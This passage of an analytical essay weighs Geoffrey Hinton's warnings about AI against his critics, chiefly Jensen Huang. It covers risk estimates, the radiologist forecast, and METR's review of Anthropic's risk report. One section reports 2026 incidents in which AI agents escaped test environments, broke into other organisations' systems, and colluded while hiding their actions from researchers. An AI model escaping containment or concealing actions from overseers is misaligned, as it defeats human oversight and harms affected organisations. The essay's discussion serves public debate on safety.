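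Still, Mitchell's objection only covers misunderstandings. A con artist understands what his victim wants and uses that knowledge to rob her. Similarly, a model could correctly identify what its users intended and give it little weight. Hinton made this distinction in the same interview, when he told *The Atlantic* that greater intelligence might make AI safer if its "main concern is our well-being", which he said it currently isn't (quoted in Ma). Anyone can ask a model what people want, but it is much harder to find out how much those wishes affect its behavior when they conflict with another goal.

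Hinton's favourite solution has the same difficulty. In 2023 he said he knew of no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. By August 2025 he had found one, a mother controlled by her baby, and he now thinks developers should give AI a "maternal instinct". "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he told Rogelberg. If this worked, the system would be motivated to look after people even when it could easily do otherwise. But developers would need to know that it had this motivation and hadn't just learned to talk as if it did, and according to Hinton they can't tell that from the weights.

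### The complaint about distraction

Mitchell also argued that speculation about extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper had made a similar complaint in March 2023, in reply to an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models. They wanted governments to deal with exploited workers, fake media and the power of a few companies.

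Hinton acknowledges these problems. He separates the risk that people will misuse AI, which "is already here", from the risk that AI itself becomes a bad actor, and says that each problem needs its own solution. For fake videos, he suggests publishers might sign their work as printers once did. Signatures wouldn't help against cyberattacks or engineered viruses, and they wouldn't help anyone find out what a model was aiming at.

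Time and political attention are limited, so the complaint could be right about a particular parliament or newspaper, but that has no bearing on whether the risk is real. Some measures would also serve both purposes. For example, an independent evaluator with access to a company's models could test them for racial bias and for attempts to deceive their developers.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also called existential fears a "distraction" in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). Unlike Gebru, who wants people to worry about what AI companies are doing now, Huang wants them to worry less.

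### "Enough predictions"

On his *New York Times* podcast on 23 September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. He added that a prediction doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it, and that such predictions do harm, for example by frightening young people out of going to college. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He had recently made similar remarks about extinction warnings in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

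According to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, Huang regards AI as software that somebody has given an objective, with no will of its own, and safety as an engineering problem. He told Klein that the year's escapes by AI agents showed two such problems: testers had failed to seal the agents off properly, and developers had failed to tell them which ways of reaching their objective were off limits.

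Hinton's argument doesn't require software to have a will, because the agent with the off switch needs only an objective and a way to compare plans. Huang's second problem is also harder than it sounds. Developers can tell a model in plain English what it must not do, but they can't tell from its weights how closely it will follow that instruction.

The two men are surprisingly close on what to do. Huang said that a company should not ship a product it can't control, and that if laboratories have no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He said that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on checking its designs, while most AI laboratories spend about 80% on making their models more capable. He expects that balance to flip. Dina (2026) reported in *'Don't ship the product'* that he also supports outside safety auditors.

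They differ over whether companies will do this on their own. Klein cited a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories, who wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this, saying that nobody forces a laboratory to ship an untested product. He is right, but a company that expects to lose its customers to a faster rival may still feel pressure to ship. Huang also has a financial stake in the answer, because he expects the computing power that laboratories use for evaluation to grow as much as tenfold, and they would presumably buy much of it from Nvidia.

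### Where the 10% to 20% comes from

Huang was right that Hinton's risk estimate isn't based on research, and Hinton had already said so himself. In July 2025 he confirmed to Thompson that he put the risk at about 20% over the next 20 years, but called such numbers "gut feelings". In August 2026 he told CNN that they amount to a "wild guess", as Scribner pointed out in his article about Huang's complaint.

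Sources differ on what the number refers to. In Thompson's interview it was the chance that AI "devours all of us" within 20 years. Rogelberg gives 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes people out after somebody develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Scribner describes it as the chance that AI causes society to collapse, which many people might survive.

These would normally have different probabilities. If the risk is 20% once superintelligence exists, and there is a 70% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, the chance of both happening in that period is at most 14%. A figure that covers both extinction and a collapse that leaves survivors would be the sum of the two chances. Someone who gives the same figure whichever event an interviewer has in mind is saying only that the outcome is likely enough to worry about.

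Hinton's public estimate of 10% to 20% also takes other people's views into account. In June 2024 he told METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that he personally thought the risk was above 50%. He gave the lower figure in public because other people he knew thought the risk was much lower.

Allowing for other people's views is sensible, but the result depends on how you combine them. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 50% and another at one in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 25%. Multiplying their odds together and taking the square root gives odds of about 1 to 100, or a risk of about 1%. Statisticians have reasons for preferring each method in different cases, so two people could combine the same two opinions and get answers that differ by a factor of 25 without either making a mistake.

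### Would you get on the bus?

Hinton answered Huang in the *Guardian* on 13 October. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a precise number before taking precautions. A passenger who would refuse to board at a 10% risk would also refuse at 5% or 20%, so it hardly matters which figure is correct. It is a weaker reply to Huang, who doubts that the figure means anything, because everyone should board if the true risk is one in a billion. A bus company can estimate its risk by counting past crashes, but there is no record of earlier superintelligent machines to count from.

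But Huang has no such record either, and a very low estimate needs evidence as much as a high one does. Hinton says AI may well lead to disaster, while Huang, who says it is safe, has a financial interest because he sells the chips it runs on. It would be wise to have a third party examine the systems, which is more or less what both men recommend.

The bus comparison also leaves out what people would lose by not boarding. Hinton thinks AI will do great good in medicine, and he told *The Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. But someone who really thought AI was as dangerous as a bus with a one-in-ten chance of crashing would probably want to slow its development as well as steer it.

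### The radiologists

Critics who call Hinton's forecasts worthless nearly always cite his prediction about radiologists. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals have hired more radiologists instead. Steve Lohr reported in *The New York Times* that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 in May 2025, 55% more than in 2016. That September, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 places for trainee radiologists, 4% more than a year earlier, and were finding it unusually hard to fill jobs.

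Hinton told Thompson that he had only been talking about interpreting images. He had never meant that nobody would need radiologists to advise patients on treatment. He had expected AI to interpret most scans by about 2021, with radiologists checking its work, and thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because doctors are more conservative than he realised. That would make it about 2031, though he wouldn't be held to an exact date. ("Having got it so wrong once, I would be foolish" to try, he said.)

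This supports part of the forecast. CBS News' *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence* reports that Hinton told "60 Minutes" in 2023 that AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images, so he may have been nearly right about what the technology could do. But it doesn't support his advice to stop training radiologists. American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped arriving in about 2021, and the country would now have several thousand fewer of them during a shortage.

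Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, argues in The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) that Hinton went wrong because he never asked what radiologists do, which is much more than read scans. Suppose reading takes up a third of their time and AI halves it. Each radiologist then saves a sixth of the working day and can handle 20% more patients. If doctors respond to cheaper, faster scans by ordering over 20% more of them, hospitals need more radiologists than before. Huang gave Klein a similar explanation.

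Cantrill concludes more broadly that Hinton makes claims far outside his expertise. This seems fair up to a point. Hinton knows as much as anyone about how hard it is to read a network's weights, but that gives him no special authority on hospitals, electricity grids or how governments behave in an emergency. His argument about extinction depends on some of these subjects. Like his forecast about radiologists, it leaves a gap between what an AI system can do and what happens in a world of cautious institutions.

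The gap may be narrower in the case he is most worried about. AI spread slowly through radiology because hospitals had to decide to buy it and doctors had to decide to trust it, but an agent can break into a computer system without anybody adopting it.

Huang is in an awkward position to claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, because Nvidia has profited from one that came true. Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work when most of his colleagues thought they wouldn't, and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics cards. In 2023 Hinton also told CBS that within five years AI might well reason better than people, which now looks like a good forecast, at least in mathematics.

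At other times, Hinton has underestimated how quickly AI would progress. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* (2026) quotes him as saying that ten years ago he "didn't believe we'd get here". He was too early about radiologists and too late about chatbots, so he isn't reliably alarmist. Like everyone else, he is not very good at predicting when things will happen.

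### What the agents did in 2026

Hinton thinks events have proved him right. According to Constantin, he told the *Guardian* that agents escaping control and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, and that now "it's all happened". During 2026 several companies disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Some agents had worked together and hidden their actions from researchers.

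These incidents support the premise about means better than anything available when Hinton left Google. Much as he had predicted, the agents cooperated in secret because it helped with the task, even though their developers hadn't asked them to.

But the evidence has limits. In the best-known case, people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so the agents hadn't invented the goal of hacking. The incidents don't show that agents generally want to survive or to rule people, either. People discovered the incidents, investigated them and carried on, so nothing that happened was irreversible. Huang can also correctly call these events failures of containment, because a properly sealed test environment would have kept the agents in even if nobody understood how they worked.

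The scientists' letter that Hinton signed on 13 October starts from the same point. About 400 researchers want an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The signatories, who include dozens of Canadian academics, expect more damaging incidents if nothing changes (paNOW, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). They want companies to keep models that can hack disconnected from the internet by default (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026), and they want the public to be told about breaches (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

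LeCun's argument about aircraft gives a reason to support that last demand. Flying became safe partly because investigators publish what they learn from accidents, so competing airlines can learn from them too. If an AI company can keep a failure to itself, only that company learns from it.

Cutting models off from the internet is a way to limit the danger without understanding them, since isolation works the same whatever a model's goals are. It is less useful when people want a model to act for them, because an isolated agent can't book a flight or answer email, and companies make their money from agents that can. Hinton would add that a sufficiently capable system might persuade someone to give it access.

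### A small tiger

Hinton compares people today to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry about what happens when it grows up. A week after the scientists' letter, METR gave an assessment of one company's models that fits this comparison fairly well.

In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means having aims their developers didn't intend. METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy.

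The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

So METR agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low and, in effect, with Hinton about why people shouldn't feel very reassured. Its reviewers could not rule out that the models had bad aims, which is the premise about ignorance. They judged the danger low because the models were not yet capable enough, and every AI company is working hard to make its models more capable. The low risk in July 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the risk will be low in July 2028, though it is evidence against the view that current models are about to kill everybody.

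METR's judgement also shows why better interpretability would be useful. If researchers could reliably find a model's aims, a company could argue that the model was safe because of those aims, and the argument would still hold for a more capable version. Researchers can currently do this only for a few problems deliberately planted in models, so companies have to rely on arguments that will stop holding as models become more capable.

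### Chernobyl, by the end of next year

In an interview published on 3 November, Hinton told Robert Booth of the *Guardian*, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Three weeks earlier, he had told the same newspaper that he wasn't predicting anything specific. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton had in mind an AI-powered attack that causes a huge power failure or brings down the financial system, not necessarily a nuclear accident. Hinton said that people could recover from it and that it might frighten world leaders into acting.

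Unlike the 10% to 20% estimate, anyone can check this forecast at the end of 2027. It is less clear what a correct forecast would prove, because Hinton allowed that the AI might be acting alone or that criminals or a hostile government might be directing it. If people directed it, the disaster would show that AI is a powerful weapon, but it would not be evidence about hidden aims. The model would even be fully understood in one sense, since it would have done exactly what the saboteurs asked.

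Knowledge of a system helps only if its operators have it and are free to act on it. Chernobyl is an odd example of the danger of ignorance, because Soviet engineers understood the physics of their reactors quite well. Some of them had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but nobody had properly warned the operators, who lowered the rods in 1986.

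The blackout Hinton forecast in November is the kind of accident LeCun's argument depends on, one that people survive and learn from. Hinton's forecast and his warning that there is no second chance can both be true, because the warning is about a later AI takeover. But if he is right that a blackout would make governments take AI seriously, it would also raise the chance of avoiding a takeover.

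He told Booth that he isn't a "doomer", but also said that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. TechRadar reported that he was as concerned about a huge gap between rich and poor, with society "torn apart", as about machines taking over. In the same month, Siobhan Kennedy of Channel 4 News asked him whether AI could exterminate mankind. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he said, without giving a number this time. According to Kennedy, he also thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

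Kennedy puts Hinton firmly among those who want to slow down. Hinton was glad that Anthropic at least warns people about its own technology, but he wasn't convinced by its argument that if it stopped, China might get there first. In July 2025 he had told Thompson that China has the same fear about America, and that the two countries could begin by working together on how to train AI that doesn't want to take over.

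Slowing down would give researchers more time to try to understand the models. Amodei expects a reliable way of scanning a model for serious faults to be developed between 2030 and 2035. If systems that can outwit people arrive before then, their developers will have to decide whether to trust them without such a scan.
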